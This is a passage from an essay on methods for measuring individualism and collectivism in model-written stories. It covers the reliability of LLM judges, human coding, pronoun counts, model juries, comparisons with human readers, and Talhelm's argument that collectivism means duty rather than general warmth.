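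The label and the rating could both be right. Patil and colleagues scored these stories on the individualist questions, but a story with a high median on those could also have a high median on the collectivist ones. The second version of Ruth's story would count as a mismatch in the collectivist corpus even if everyone agreed that it was collectivist. Scoring all 28 stories on both sets of questions would show how often this happens. To distinguish between the other two explanations, people who know the traditions would have to read the stories and answer the questions without seeing the labels.

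A judge may also favor one end of the scale regardless of the story. People tend to agree with survey statements. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models do too, and found that in English they leaned toward "no". GPT-4o chose the second of two named options on 1,265 of 3,394 questions. When Braun rephrased the questions so that the second option became "no", GPT-4o chose it 2,145 times. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when Braun asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement.

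The items in Patil and colleagues' questionnaire are worded as yes/no questions but answered on a scale from 1 to 5, so a lean toward "no" would lower the ratings on both sets. This could help explain why nearly all the individualist stories scored low on the collectivist questions, but not why so many collectivist stories scored high on the individualist ones. Braun used only legal texts and one-word answers, so the effect on ratings of fiction may differ. Scoring every story on both sets would give some protection, because a lean that lowers both medians equally does not change the gap between them.

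### Why steady ratings are not enough

Patil and colleagues had the model rate some of the stories ten times each and found that the ratings were stable. This check is useful because models often give the same text different ratings. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well model judges agreed with their own earlier ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On MTBench, a set of questions for chatbots, Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507, both well below the usual standard of 0.8. On a set of summaries, DeepSeek-R1 was consistent when it rated coherence but not when it rated fluency.

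Because the consistency of answers can vary this much between questions, a repeat test is most informative when it covers each of the 40 questions separately. The median can stay at 3 while individual answers change.

A judge can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. One that treats every named heroine as a sign of individualism will give Ruth the same inflated score ten times in a row. A judge that gives nearly every story the same score will also look reliable. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the chatbot answers nearly the same middling scores for autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation, and the researchers left those scores out of their analysis.

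Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured how consistent and how accurate language models are as judges. Nine people and two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with each model scoring every answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, compared with an average of 0.967 between any two people. On the writing tasks, which are closest to fiction, the models' correlations were 0.156 and 0.132, respectively.

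Both judges are much weaker than GPT-4o, and they were rating the output of GPT-2, a very old model, so the figures are a poor guide to GPT-4o's accuracy. But they do show that a repeat test cannot measure its accuracy.

Adding more models as judges may not solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, but each model's scores correlated with the human average at only 0.16 to 0.33. These low correlations may be partly due to the human average, which is an unreliable standard when the annotators agree so little. But the models could also be agreeing because they make the same mistakes. If two judges both mistake an active heroine for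 a sign of an individualist story, their agreement would make the wrong score look reliable.

The obvious check is to have people rate the same stories, but Patil and colleagues report no human ratings. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) had three people compare 50 pairs of model-written bedtime stories, with one story in each pair for a daughter and the other for a son. The raters judged which story in each pair emphasized qualities such as agency (initiative and independent decisions), communion (kindness and cooperation), ability and family more. These qualities overlap with the questionnaire's features, although kindness is not the same as collectivism.

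The raters agreed well on these four qualities, with alphas from 0.758 to 0.797. A language model far newer than GPT-4o, identified in the study as GPT Astra-6, then judged the same pairs by the same criteria. Its ratings agreed only weakly with the median human rating, with a weighted kappa of 0.184 to 0.359, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

All three raters in this comparison were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds. Their similarity may have helped them agree, and raters from elsewhere might have seen the stories differently. Muthukumarana and colleagues also used pairs of stories whose prompts differed only in the child's gender, so the contrasts may have been subtler than the one between a rags-to-riches tale and a village legend. GPT-4o may do better on broader contrasts, but the 15 disputed stories are a good reason to check its answers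 against human readers' answers.

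## Human coders, word counts and comparison with human-written stories

Psychologists were comparing the values in stories, songs and advertisements from different countries long before language models could write them. Some had people record what happens in each plot, and others counted words. More recent studies have several models rate a text together, or compare what models write with what people write. These methods measure different features of a story, so the same text can score as individualist on one and collectivist on another.

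### What human coders record

In content analysis, researchers define a set of categories, and readers known as coders assign each part of a text to one of them. Suprawati, Anggoro and Bukatko (2014), in *I think I can*, used the method on 60 storybooks for three- and four-year-olds, 20 each from the United States, Japan and Indonesia. A coder who did not know the hypotheses picked out the main character of each book and every obstacle that could keep the character from a goal. The coder then recorded:

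- whether the obstacle was internal, such as a boy who thinks he is too small for basketball, or external, such as someone taking his ball;
- whether the main character overcame it alone or with help;
- whether the character reached the goal in the end, and who benefited.

In the festival story, Ruth faces external obstacles (the planned sale and the council's ban), overcomes them mostly alone, and shares the benefit with the town. These categories separate who acts from who benefits, which a single median score does not.

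The averages for the three countries were not what the usual labels would suggest:

| Average per book | United States | Japan | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of obstacles | 4.5 | 4.75 | 2.6 |
| Share that were internal | 45% | 18% | 36% |
| Share the main character overcame alone | 44% | 77% | 61% |

Japanese characters solved significantly more of their problems alone than American characters did. The difference in internal obstacles was only suggestive, and the countries did not differ clearly in who benefited. No book in any country ended with only other characters benefiting.

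Suprawati and colleagues think the Japanese books teach personal responsibility, because the characters have to deal with problems they did not cause. They connect this with research in which Japanese students kept trying after a failure more than North American students did. A character who struggles on alone may therefore be doing what others expect, which is closer to duty than to self-expression. This is another reason not to treat models' stories as individualist just because their protagonists tend to drive the resolution. By that measure, these Japanese picture books would be more individualist than the American ones.

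The choice of benchmark also matters. If characters in a model's picture books solved three-quarters of their problems alone, that share would be close to the one in the Japanese books but well above the one in the American books.

The study is small. The coder read the Japanese and Indonesian books in English translation, and a second coder checked only ten books, all of them American. So we don't know how well two coders would have agreed on the translated books, or whether Japanese readers would have seen the same obstacles. The Indonesian books were also much shorter, which could explain why they had fewer obstacles.

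How researchers choose the books also affects the comparison. *Cultural Differences in Visual Contents in Picture Books* (2020) used the same rule in the United States and Japan, selecting books that at least two of five public library websites recommended. Such a rule is safer than choosing stories by theme, as Patil and colleagues did with rags-to-riches tales, because it does not build the expected difference into the sample.

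Even when coders agree, they may be recording something other than collectivism. *Emotion displays in media* (2014) found that Romanian and Turkish storybooks showed more emotional figures per page than American ones, and more emotions directed at members of other groups. It interprets both as possible signs of collectivism. The figures are easy to count, but Hofstede's definition of collectivism is about loyalty to one's own group, so emotions toward outsiders are weak evidence of collectivism.

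One study of 60 books is too little to show what American or Japanese stories are like in general. *Measuring Culture Outside the Head* (Morling and Lamoreaux, 2008) combined many studies of "cultural products", meaning public texts and images such as books and advertisements. Overall, Western products were more individualist and less collectivist than products from countries usually considered collectivist, and the differences were larger than those in people's descriptions of themselves. The Japanese picture books depart from this pattern on one feature, which does not contradict an overall result drawn from many kinds of product.

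One possible reason for the larger differences is that people adjust their survey answers to look good. *Increases in Individualistic Words and Phrases in American Books, 1960–2008* (2012) says cultural products are free of this bias. Stories by language models may not share that advantage, because post-training teaches models to produce text that people rate highly.

### Agreement beyond chance

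Suprawati and colleagues report a reliability of 0.78 between their two coders but do not name the statistic. If 0.78 is the share of decisions on which they agreed, some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 50 solutions into "alone" and "with help". They agree on "alone" for 30 and "with help" for 10. They disagree on the other 10, with each coder choosing "alone" for five. Their observed agreement is 40 out of 50, or 0.80.

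Each coder chose "alone" 70% of the time. Two people guessing at that rate would both say "alone" for 49% of the solutions (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "with help" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

If the coders still disagree on 10 solutions, five each way, but both choose "alone" for the other 40, they never agree that a character had help. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but each coder now chooses "alone" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11.

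This could easily happen with machine-written stories if nearly all the protagonists act alone. Two coders, or two model judges, could agree on most stories even if neither could recognize the rare collectivist one. For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats confusing 1 with 5 as a bigger disagreement than confusing 4 with 5.

### Counting words

Counting words is much cheaper than paying coders. *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan* (2017) sets out the usual assumption that as a culture becomes more individualist, its writers use "I", "me" and "my" more and "we", "us" and "our" less. A program checks each word against a list and reports the share of words in each category. In "I sold my bike", half the words are first-person singular pronouns.

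Golubickis, Jalalian and colleagues (2026), in *Are societies becoming more self-centric?*, counted pronouns in 2,000 hit songs, the top ten from each year's American, German, Japanese and Hong Kong charts between 1970 and 2019. The share of first-person singular pronouns rose in the United States and Germany but not in Japan or Hong Kong. Trends for first-person plural pronouns, such as "we", did not differ in this way.

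An earlier study of American books, which Golubickis and colleagues cite, found that first-person singular pronouns rose by 42% between 1960 and 2008, while first-person plural pronouns fell by 10%. But the two do not always move in opposite directions, so it is better to report them separately, like Triandis and Gelfand's two orientations, rather than as a ratio.

Pronouns can easily mislead when the unit is a single story. Consider two sentences of 13 words each:

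- "I gave up my place at art school because my father needed me."
- "We all went our own ways, and none of us ever looked back."

Counting pronouns would classify the sentence about the father as individualist because it has four singular pronouns and no plural ones, even though the narrator gives up a personal goal for a parent. The sentence about going separate ways describes a group breaking up, but it would count as collectivist because it has three plural pronouns and no singular ones.

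Fiction poses a further problem because many stories have no "I" or "we" outside the dialogue. Ruth's story has neither, so a first-person count would give it zero for both orientations. If Ruth narrated the same story herself, its individualism score would rise sharply with no change to the plot. A comparison of models could then end up measuring how often each one uses first-person narrators.

*Increase of Collectivistic Expression in China During the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2021) suggests a broader rule, developed for Chinese social media posts, that treats all singular pronouns as signs of individualism and all plural ones as signs of collectivism. In Ruth's story, seven singular pronouns refer to Ruth and two plural ones refer to other people, so the rule would classify it as individualist. But it would classify almost any story about one woman the same way, even if she spends her life obeying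 her parents.

Researchers also count words for values and groups. Golubickis and colleagues give "unique" and "all about me" as examples of language that became more common in American books, and the Chinese study counted words related to groups as well as pronouns. Such lists work for stories in the third person, but they count a word regardless of its context. "The town never forgave her for being unique" would count toward individualism. gpt-4o-mini's frequent use of "village" and "share" could make its stories look collectivist even when one person does all the work.

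### Languages that drop the pronoun

Pronoun counts are even harder to compare across languages. In Turkish, "I stayed for my family" is "Ailem için kaldım". The ending of *kaldım* means "I" and the ending of *ailem* means "my", so the English sentence has two first-person singular pronouns and the Turkish one has none.

Turkish speakers often use the word for "I" for emphasis or contrast. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (2026), a study of Turkish teenagers, therefore warns that the word's frequency may not mean the same thing in Turkish as in English. A Turkish story that rarely uses "I" could focus on its narrator as much as an English story that uses it often.

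*Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (2017) notes that people from collectivist cultures are more likely to drop personal pronouns. If grammar and culture are linked in this way, correcting for dropped pronouns as a feature of grammar could also remove part of the cultural difference.

Translating everything into English does not fully solve the problem either. *A corpus-based investigation of the English translations of Mao Zedong's speeches* found that three English translations used "I" significantly less than ordinary spoken English. It offers two explanations, which are that Chinese leaders play down the individual and that Chinese uses fewer personal pronouns than English. Readers cannot tell from the translated text alone how much each contributed. A researcher who translated a model's Chinese stories before counting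 words would face the same difficulty.

Golubickis and colleagues instead analyzed each song in its original language. This preserves nuances that translation would lose, but the grammatical differences between languages remain. Comparing changes over time within a language, as they did, is safer than comparing levels between languages. For model-written stories, the equivalent would be to compare human and machine stories in the same language.

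### A jury of models

Language models can judge a text's meaning as well as its words. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a jury of four models to score answers from eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from the United States, and GLM-4, Qwen-14b and two versions of Ernie from China. These models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful.

The study takes its nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a research program that surveyed 17,370 people in 62 societies. Two of the dimensions are kinds of collectivism. Institutional collectivism is how much organizations and societies encourage and reward sharing resources and acting together. In-group collectivism is how much people express pride, loyalty and cohesiveness in their organizations or families. The conflicts in family stories are closer to in-group collectivism than to institutional collectivism.

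Karinshak and colleagues gave each model 900 open-ended prompts, 100 for each dimension. People wrote 90 of them, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Each prompt described a situation and asked for a decision with a short explanation. In one, a professor can give a bonus point to each student who submits a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students do. All four US models chose to reward individual students, while GLM-4, Qwen and Ernie 3.5 preferred the group reward.

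Four jurors (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b) rated every answer from 1 to 7. To combine their ratings, Karinshak and colleagues had people rate 216 answers and used 144 of them to find the weights that best reproduced the human ratings. The result was:

score = 0.619 × GPT-4 + 0.433 × Claude − 0.016 × Ernie + 0.014 × Qwen − 0.372 if the answer is in Chinese + a constant

The two American jurors determined the score almost entirely. If both Chinese jurors changed a rating from 1 to 7, the score would fall by about 0.01. When jurors mostly agree, this method can give nearly all the weight to those that match human ratings slightly better, so the results don't prove that the Chinese jurors were bad judges. But the jury's verdicts were not balanced, even though it had two American and two Chinese members. GPT-4, the most influential juror, was also rating its own answers.

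The jury's scores explained 88% of the variation in the human ratings on the 72 answers held back for testing. This is a strong result, but there were only about eight answers for each of the nine dimensions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the jury matches human raters on collectivism in particular.

The table compares the jury's scores with GLOBE's human survey and with the numbers the models chose when they answered the survey questions directly:

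| Source | Institutional collectivism | In-group collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| US models, open answers | 4.59 | 4.51 |
| US models, survey questions | 3.83 | 3.28 |
| US people | 4.17 | 5.77 |
| Chinese models, open answers | 4.84 | 5.10 |
| Chinese models, survey questions | 5.08 | 4.65 |
| Chinese people | 4.56 | 5.09 |

In open answers, the Chinese models scored significantly higher than the US models on both kinds of collectivism. Among people, though, Americans scored higher than Chinese respondents on in-group collectivism. The Chinese models nearly matched Chinese people on this measure, while the US models scored far lower than Americans. Comparing only the two groups of models would not show how they differ from people.

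Karinshak and colleagues trust the open answers more than the survey numbers, because some models seemed to give high or low numbers regardless of the question. GLM-4, for example, averaged above 5 on every dimension.

The gap between the Chinese and US models also depends on the correction for language. Without the 0.372 deduction for Chinese answers, and with the other weights unchanged, the gap in institutional collectivism would grow from 0.26 to 0.63. The Chinese models answered in Chinese and the US models in English, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the language it answered in.

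The prompts are mostly about decisions at work or in other organizations, and the answers are under 100 words. A jury could use the same approach on stories, but it would need new human ratings, because recognizing an explicit choice about bonus points is easier than working out why a son in a story stayed at home.

### Comparing models with readers

None of these methods alone shows what is normal for human writers or readers. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) addresses this for the morals of stories. It gives the example of Aesop's ant, which works hard and refuses to share its food with the grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, while a more collectivist reader may conclude that those who have plenty should share.

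Wu and Piper took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country with its own main language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 resulting texts, three readers each wrote a moral, giving 588 human morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models then wrote morals for the same texts, after being prompted to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

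To compare morals, Wu and Piper used programs that convert a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the sentences mean nearly the same thing. They asked two questions:

- For the same story in the same language, is a model's moral as close to a reader's as two readers' morals are to each other?
- For the same story in different languages, are a model's morals more alike than those of human readers?

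Among morals written in the same language, those from GPT-4o and Gemini were more similar to human readers' morals than the readers' morals were to one another. This was not true of the smaller models. A moral can be this similar to the readers' morals if it combines their ideas, much like an average. For example, if three readers write "Work hard", "Help your family" and "Don't be too proud", a moral about working hard for your family without boasting could be more similar to each of them than they are to one another.

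Nearly all the models produced morals that were significantly more alike across languages than the human readers' morals. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages and in Gemini's in seven. Two smaller models' morals varied more than the readers' did, but they also matched the readers' poorly, so the variation probably reflects low quality rather than cultural sensitivity.

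Wu and Piper see the similarity of models' morals across languages as a possible lack of cultural sensitivity, but their human results suggest that much of it may reflect a lack of the ordinary differences between individuals. Readers' morals had an average similarity of 0.42 across languages. This rose by only 0.011 when the readers shared a language, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. People therefore disagreed almost as much with readers from their own country as with readers from elsewhere. A model that lacks these individual differences could produce similar morals in every language even if it handles the small differences between cultures well.

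Researchers could test this by having a model write several morals in each language. If two of its Korean morals were slightly more alike than a Korean and a Polish one, by about the same margin as in people's morals, the model would be reproducing the cultural difference even though its morals are similar overall.

Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the morals that readers wrote because those morals looked too much like a model's output. This filtering could exaggerate the difference between people and models, but the main results held with the discarded morals included. The readers also saw only summaries of novels, which may have left out culturally specific details.

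In a separate survey with more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own language and region, though whether the moral fitted the story mattered much more. They preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition, even when the human morals came from their own culture. A high preference rating is therefore poor evidence that a moral is typical of the reader's culture.

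Similarity scores do not show whether a moral is individualist or collectivist, so Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini label the morals with ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The models used common values such as security and benevolence more than people did, and rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism less. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that models turn every story into a lesson about personal success. But benevolence can mean general kindness rather than duty, so the result does not show that the morals are collectivist.

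The two labelers agreed on 85.3% of their yes/no decisions, but as the kappa example shows, much of that agreement can be due to chance when most answers are the same. Gemini also gave considerably more "yes" labels than GPT-4o, so the order of the values is more reliable than their exact percentages.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in cost and in the languages they can handle, as well as in what they detect:

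| Method | Cost | Languages | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | High, since people read every story | Any language with suitable coders, or translations | Who acts, who helps and who benefits | Small samples, and coders may miss unfamiliar customs |
| Word counts | Very low | Those with a word list, though levels are hard to compare | Changes in vocabulary across large collections | Ignores meaning, and depends on grammar and the narrator |
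| Model judges, with a questionnaire or as a jury | Low per story, plus human ratings to check them | Many, but accuracy needs checking in each | Any feature the instructions describe | Judges can share the same bias |
| Similarity to human writing | High at first, but the human texts are reusable | Those with comparable human texts | Sameness and distance from human writers | Does not show which way a story leans |

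Combining methods would make sense for a collection as large as Rettberg and Wigers's 11,800 stories. Word counts could quickly show where the same vocabulary recurs. Coders from several of the countries could then read a few hundred stories and record who acted, who benefited and whether anyone had a duty. If a model judge agreed with the coders in each language, it could score the remaining stories.

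The coders would also need to read human stories written from similar prompts, without knowing which stories were written by people and which by a model. Suprawati and colleagues' categories would be a good start, but they would need another for why the character acted. Without it, a daughter who repairs her family's boat alone because she loves sailing would get the same code as one who does it because her brothers are away and the family has to eat.

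## Whether the scores measure collectivism

To code why a character acts, a researcher first has to decide which reasons count as collectivist, and psychologists may have been counting the wrong ones. In *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Thomas Talhelm and colleagues argue that the usual surveys of collectivism confuse general friendliness with binding duties toward particular people. If they are right, a questionnaire about stories could have the same fault, and even a careful coder or an accurate LLM judge would reproduce it.

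### Surveys that could not tell East from West

Psychologists wrote many collectivism questionnaires in the 1990s. Dolan (2026) reports in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* that scholars of East Asian history, anthropology and politics widely expected East Asians to score higher than Westerners, but the results often contradicted this expectation.

In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), Heine, Lehman and colleagues found 76 published comparisons of East Asians with North Americans, based on 21 measures of individualism or collectivism. The difference went in the expected direction in 42 and in the opposite direction in 34. Tossing a coin 76 times would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten. Heine and colleagues counted parts of questionnaires, so one study could supply several comparisons,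 though Dolan describes the figure as 76 studies.

Some individual results looked even stranger. *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, an earlier essay by Talhelm published by the Association for Psychological Science, cites a review in which Americans scored as more collectivist than people in Japan, the Philippines and Tanzania. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), by Talhelm and three co-authors on Research Communities by Springer Nature, reports that researchers twice asked people in China and the United States how much they valued independence. They found no difference the first time, and the second time the Chinese participants valued it more.

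### Warmth and duty

Many of the survey statements describe pleasant feelings about other people, such as "I feel good when I cooperate with others" and "I like sharing little things with my neighbors". Talhelm and colleagues call this outlook "warm fuzzy" collectivism. Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, quotes its four elements from their paper:

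- feeling warm emotions about other people;
- expressing positive emotions and identifying with others;
- rejecting self-interest, competition and negative feelings about others;
- extending all of this to everyone, with no sharp line between close and distant relationships.

Their alternative, responsibilism, is about duties to specific people, such as parents, relatives and close friends. A typical statement is "We should keep our aging parents with us at home". Someone can agree with this statement and still find their parents hard to live with.

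Specialists confuse the two as well. Most of the cultural psychologists in the study expected Americans to agree more than Chinese people that "Winning is everything". They also expected Chinese people to agree more that "My relationships with others are more important than my own accomplishments". Rutar gives the actual averages, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
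| Winning is everything | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Relationships are more important than accomplishments | 4.6 | 3.7 |

The experts were wrong about both statements. This suggests how a survey that mixes duty statements with warm ones could show no difference between Chinese and American respondents. If Chinese respondents scored one point higher than Americans on each of five duty statements and one point lower on each of five warm ones, the two groups' totals would be equal.

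Talhelm and colleagues tested a responsibilism scale on 12,247 people in 100 countries, which together have about 90% of the world's population. A press release, ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, reports that scores were highest in Africa and South Asia. East, Southeast and Central Asia came next, while North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The scale had little overlap with eight of the most-cited collectivism scales, and it was better than the older measures at predicting three things:

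- how many people live alone;
- whether people give blood for relatives or for strangers;
- whether people think they should lie in court for a friend.

Strong ties do not have to be harmonious. In a study described in Talhelm's earlier essay, people in China and the United States read about an eager coworker who offers to look over an important project, and then wrote what might happen next. Suspicion of the coworker appeared in 38% of the Chinese responses and 16% of the American ones. In one response, the coworker "accidentally" throws away some of the pages to prevent a promotion. Yet the Chinese participants were also more likely to see coworkers as family.

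That task is a small test of fiction that a language model could easily take. The results also matter for scoring stories, because a plot full of grudges and suspicion can come from a place with strong group ties, and a judge who equates collectivism with harmony would score it too low.

### Two other explanations

Other psychologists had already blamed the surveys' failure on how people answer. One possible cause is response styles, which are habits of using a rating scale the same way regardless of the question. Some people agree with almost everything, even statements designed to be opposites. Talhelm's earlier essay describes people who say both that they often do their "own thing" and that they find pleasure in other people's company.

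These habits vary with culture and survey format. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* found that on ordinary agreement scales, the tendency to agree was strongest where people valued harmony and similarity. When people compared themselves with short portraits of others, the tendency was strongest where they valued self-reliance. A correction that works for one format could therefore make scores from another less accurate.

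The second explanation is the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves against those around them. Heine and colleagues illustrate it with height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels tall in a country where the average is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels short where the average is 6 feet. If both rate their own height, the shorter man gives himself the higher score. Similarly, a Japanese student surrounded by dutiful classmates may not feel especially dutiful.

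To test this, Heine and colleagues recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone answered the same questionnaire in three versions. The results depended on the comparison it asked for:

| People compared themselves with | More independent | More interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Canadians | No significant difference |
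| People from the other country | Canadians | Japanese |
| People from their own country | No significant difference | Canadians |

Only the second comparison produced the expected pattern on both measures. The participants could have been repeating stereotypes about each other's countries, so Heine and colleagues also analyzed older surveys that mentioned no comparison. Canadians of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than Canadians of Asian descent. Japanese students who had spent time in the West differed in the same direction from those who had not. Yet Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese people on both independence and interdependence. The differences within each country, where people presumably judged themselves by the same standard, were in the expected direction but accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in scores.

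Heine and colleagues trusted experts more than the surveys. They asked 14 specialists on Japan, who had lived there an average of 23.6 years, about 23 survey statements. On every statement, the experts as a group expected Japanese people and North Americans to differ in the usual direction. Talhelm and colleagues' results make expert opinion a weaker standard, because experts can share a mistaken picture of collectivism.

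The success of the duty statements favors Talhelm's explanation, because people answered those by rating their agreement too. If the rating scale were the whole problem, the duty statements should also have failed. But they may succeed partly because they are more concrete. Talhelm notes that "my own thing" could mean red shoes to a high schooler in Shanghai and 30 years of living alone to a New Yorker. Keeping aging parents at home is much less ambiguous. A survey that included vague duty statements and concrete warm ones would help separate the effect of duty from the effect of concreteness. All three explanations could be partly right.

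### Objections to the new scale

Some of the evidence for the responsibilism scale is not fully independent of it. The scale includes a question about whether parents should live with their children, so its scores should predict how many people live alone. Wealth could also affect both the scores and the number of people living alone, since living alone is expensive. Whether people give blood for relatives or strangers is a better test because it is less closely related to the survey questions, though it may depend on how a country's hospitals collect blood.

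The regional ranking is not strong evidence by itself either. Talhelm's earlier essay reported that the statements that "worked" in older surveys were mostly about duties. A new scale built around such statements would probably separate the same regions, whether or not duty is the best definition of collectivism.

A reader of that essay asked whether familism, or devotion to family, should be kept separate from collectivism, since researchers have used the statement about aging parents to measure familism among Hispanic people. Downes (2026), commenting on the 2026 paper, accepts that it may have found a real mischaracterization but objects to its "loaded terminology". The phrase "warm fuzzy" does make one kind of concern for others sound less serious than the other.

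*Individualism–Collectivism* (2025) poses a more substantial challenge because it defines collectivism differently and reaches a different conclusion about East Asia. Its index uses nationally representative surveys and covers 102 countries. Harris (2025), in *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*, describes the index's three parts as freedom versus conformity, tolerance versus exclusion, and equality versus discrimination. Japan and the United States differ by only 2.2 points out of 100, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar are the most collectivist. Individualism correlates with economic development, so rich East Asian societies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan score high on it.

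The findings of both studies could be correct, because the studies measured different things. A man who supports his parents for 20 years and doesn't mind how his neighbors live would count as collectivist on a scale of duty but individualist on an index of freedom and tolerance. In both studies, individualist societies are not especially selfish, so a kind heroine is poor evidence of a collectivist story under either definition.

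### The festival story without its warmth

Talhelm and colleagues studied survey answers, not fiction, so applying their distinction to stories is an extrapolation. The festival story shows what difference it could make. In this version, Ruth has a duty and the happy ending is gone:

Ruth loves her job at a city bank, but her father can no longer run Milford's lantern festival, and in her family the eldest child always takes over. She resigns and takes the train home. She pays for the festival with her savings and paints every poster herself. When the council tries to ban it, she goes to the meeting alone and talks them out of it. Few people come, and two families who have not spoken for years hang their lanterns at opposite ends of the street. Ruth packs the lanterns away and writes next year's date in her father's ledger.

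The table gives plausible ratings of collectivism for both versions, but as before, the numbers are illustrative. All nine questions come from the questionnaire in *From We to Me*, and the first six are the ones used for the original story.

| Collectivist question | Original | Duty version |
|---|---|---|
| Do group decisions or traditions cause the turning points? | 1 | 4 |
| Does communal support overcome the obstacles? | 2 | 2 |
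| Is the showdown a joint effort? | 2 | 2 |
| Does the story end in reconciliation? | 4 | 1 |
| Is solidarity a virtue? | 4 | 2 |
| Does the payoff come from restored harmony? | 5 | 1 |
| Do relationships rest on duty and loyalty? | 1 | 5 |
| Do norms and expectations guide people's actions? | 2 | 5 |
| Do family expectations outrank personal preferences? | 1 | 5 |

On the first six questions, the original has a median of 3 and the duty version a median of 2, so the original seems more collectivist. On the last three, the medians are 1 and 5, so the duty version seems more collectivist. On all nine, both versions have a median of 2. A researcher who reported only that figure would conclude that the stories were equally collectivist, although one is about a happy town and the other is about an obligation that makes Ruth lose the job she loves.

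This also suggests another reading of the small-town plot, whose heroine is warm toward the whole town but has no unwelcome duties. If warmth toward people in general is more common in individualist countries, as Talhelm and colleagues found, a cozy community ending may fit American culture well, and the plot would be a poor counterexample to the idea that models favor individualism. Testing this would require scoring the stories separately for warmth and duty.

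### What the 20 collectivist questions ask

Most of the collectivist questions in the questionnaire are not about duty. A reasonable sorting looks like this, though other readers might move a few of them:

| What the question is about | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Duties, roles and norms | 6 | Praise for filling roles; a self defined by roles; actions guided by norms; relationships based on duty; conflict over roles or norms; family expectations outranking preferences |
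| Solidarity, joint action or harmony | 10 | A story driven by the group; communal support; shared credit; success through the group; threats to the group; joint showdowns; discovery of shared values; reconciliation; equality; a payoff in restored harmony |
| A mixture | 4 | Group ambitions, including family honor; turning points set by group decisions or traditions; solidarity and communal responsibility as virtues; relationships that require people to consider others |

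A story about a friendly community could easily get high ratings on many of these ten questions. But warm feelings are not quite the same as solidarity, since villagers can dig a well together without liking one another.

This balance matters a great deal because the score is a median. Suppose a story gets 5 on the ten solidarity questions, 3 on the four mixed ones and 1 on the six duty questions. Its median is 4, so it counts as collectivist. A second story that gets 5 on the duty questions, 3 on the mixed ones and 1 on the solidarity questions has a median of only 2. Even getting 5 on all the mixed questions would only raise its median to 3, so a story about duty alone can never score above neutral.

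The imbalance could explain some of the 15 stories that were labelled collectivist but that GPT-4o did not rate that way. *From We to Me* scored those stories on the individualist questions, which have a similar problem. A son who works alone for years to pay his father's debts could get high ratings for self-reliance, personal focus and facing the final obstacle by himself. Fewer than half of the questions ask whether he was free to do otherwise.

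The question about equality treats it as collectivist, but *Individualism–Collectivism* counts equality, in the sense of not discriminating between groups, as individualist. A story in which a town welcomes an outsider as an equal could therefore score as more collectivist on the first scale and more individualist on the second.

A better questionnaire would report duty and warmth as separate scores. For duty, the judge could answer concrete questions about the plot:

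- Does a character give up something they want because of a particular relationship?
- Could the character have refused without losing anyone's respect or support?
- Does the story treat refusal as wrong?
- Does the obligation extend to relatives and friends only, or to strangers as well?

The last question is useful because the questionnaire has no question about how far concern for others extends. Nursing a father and organizing a party for the whole town may both be kind, but they are very different acts by Talhelm's definition.

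### When the judge makes the error

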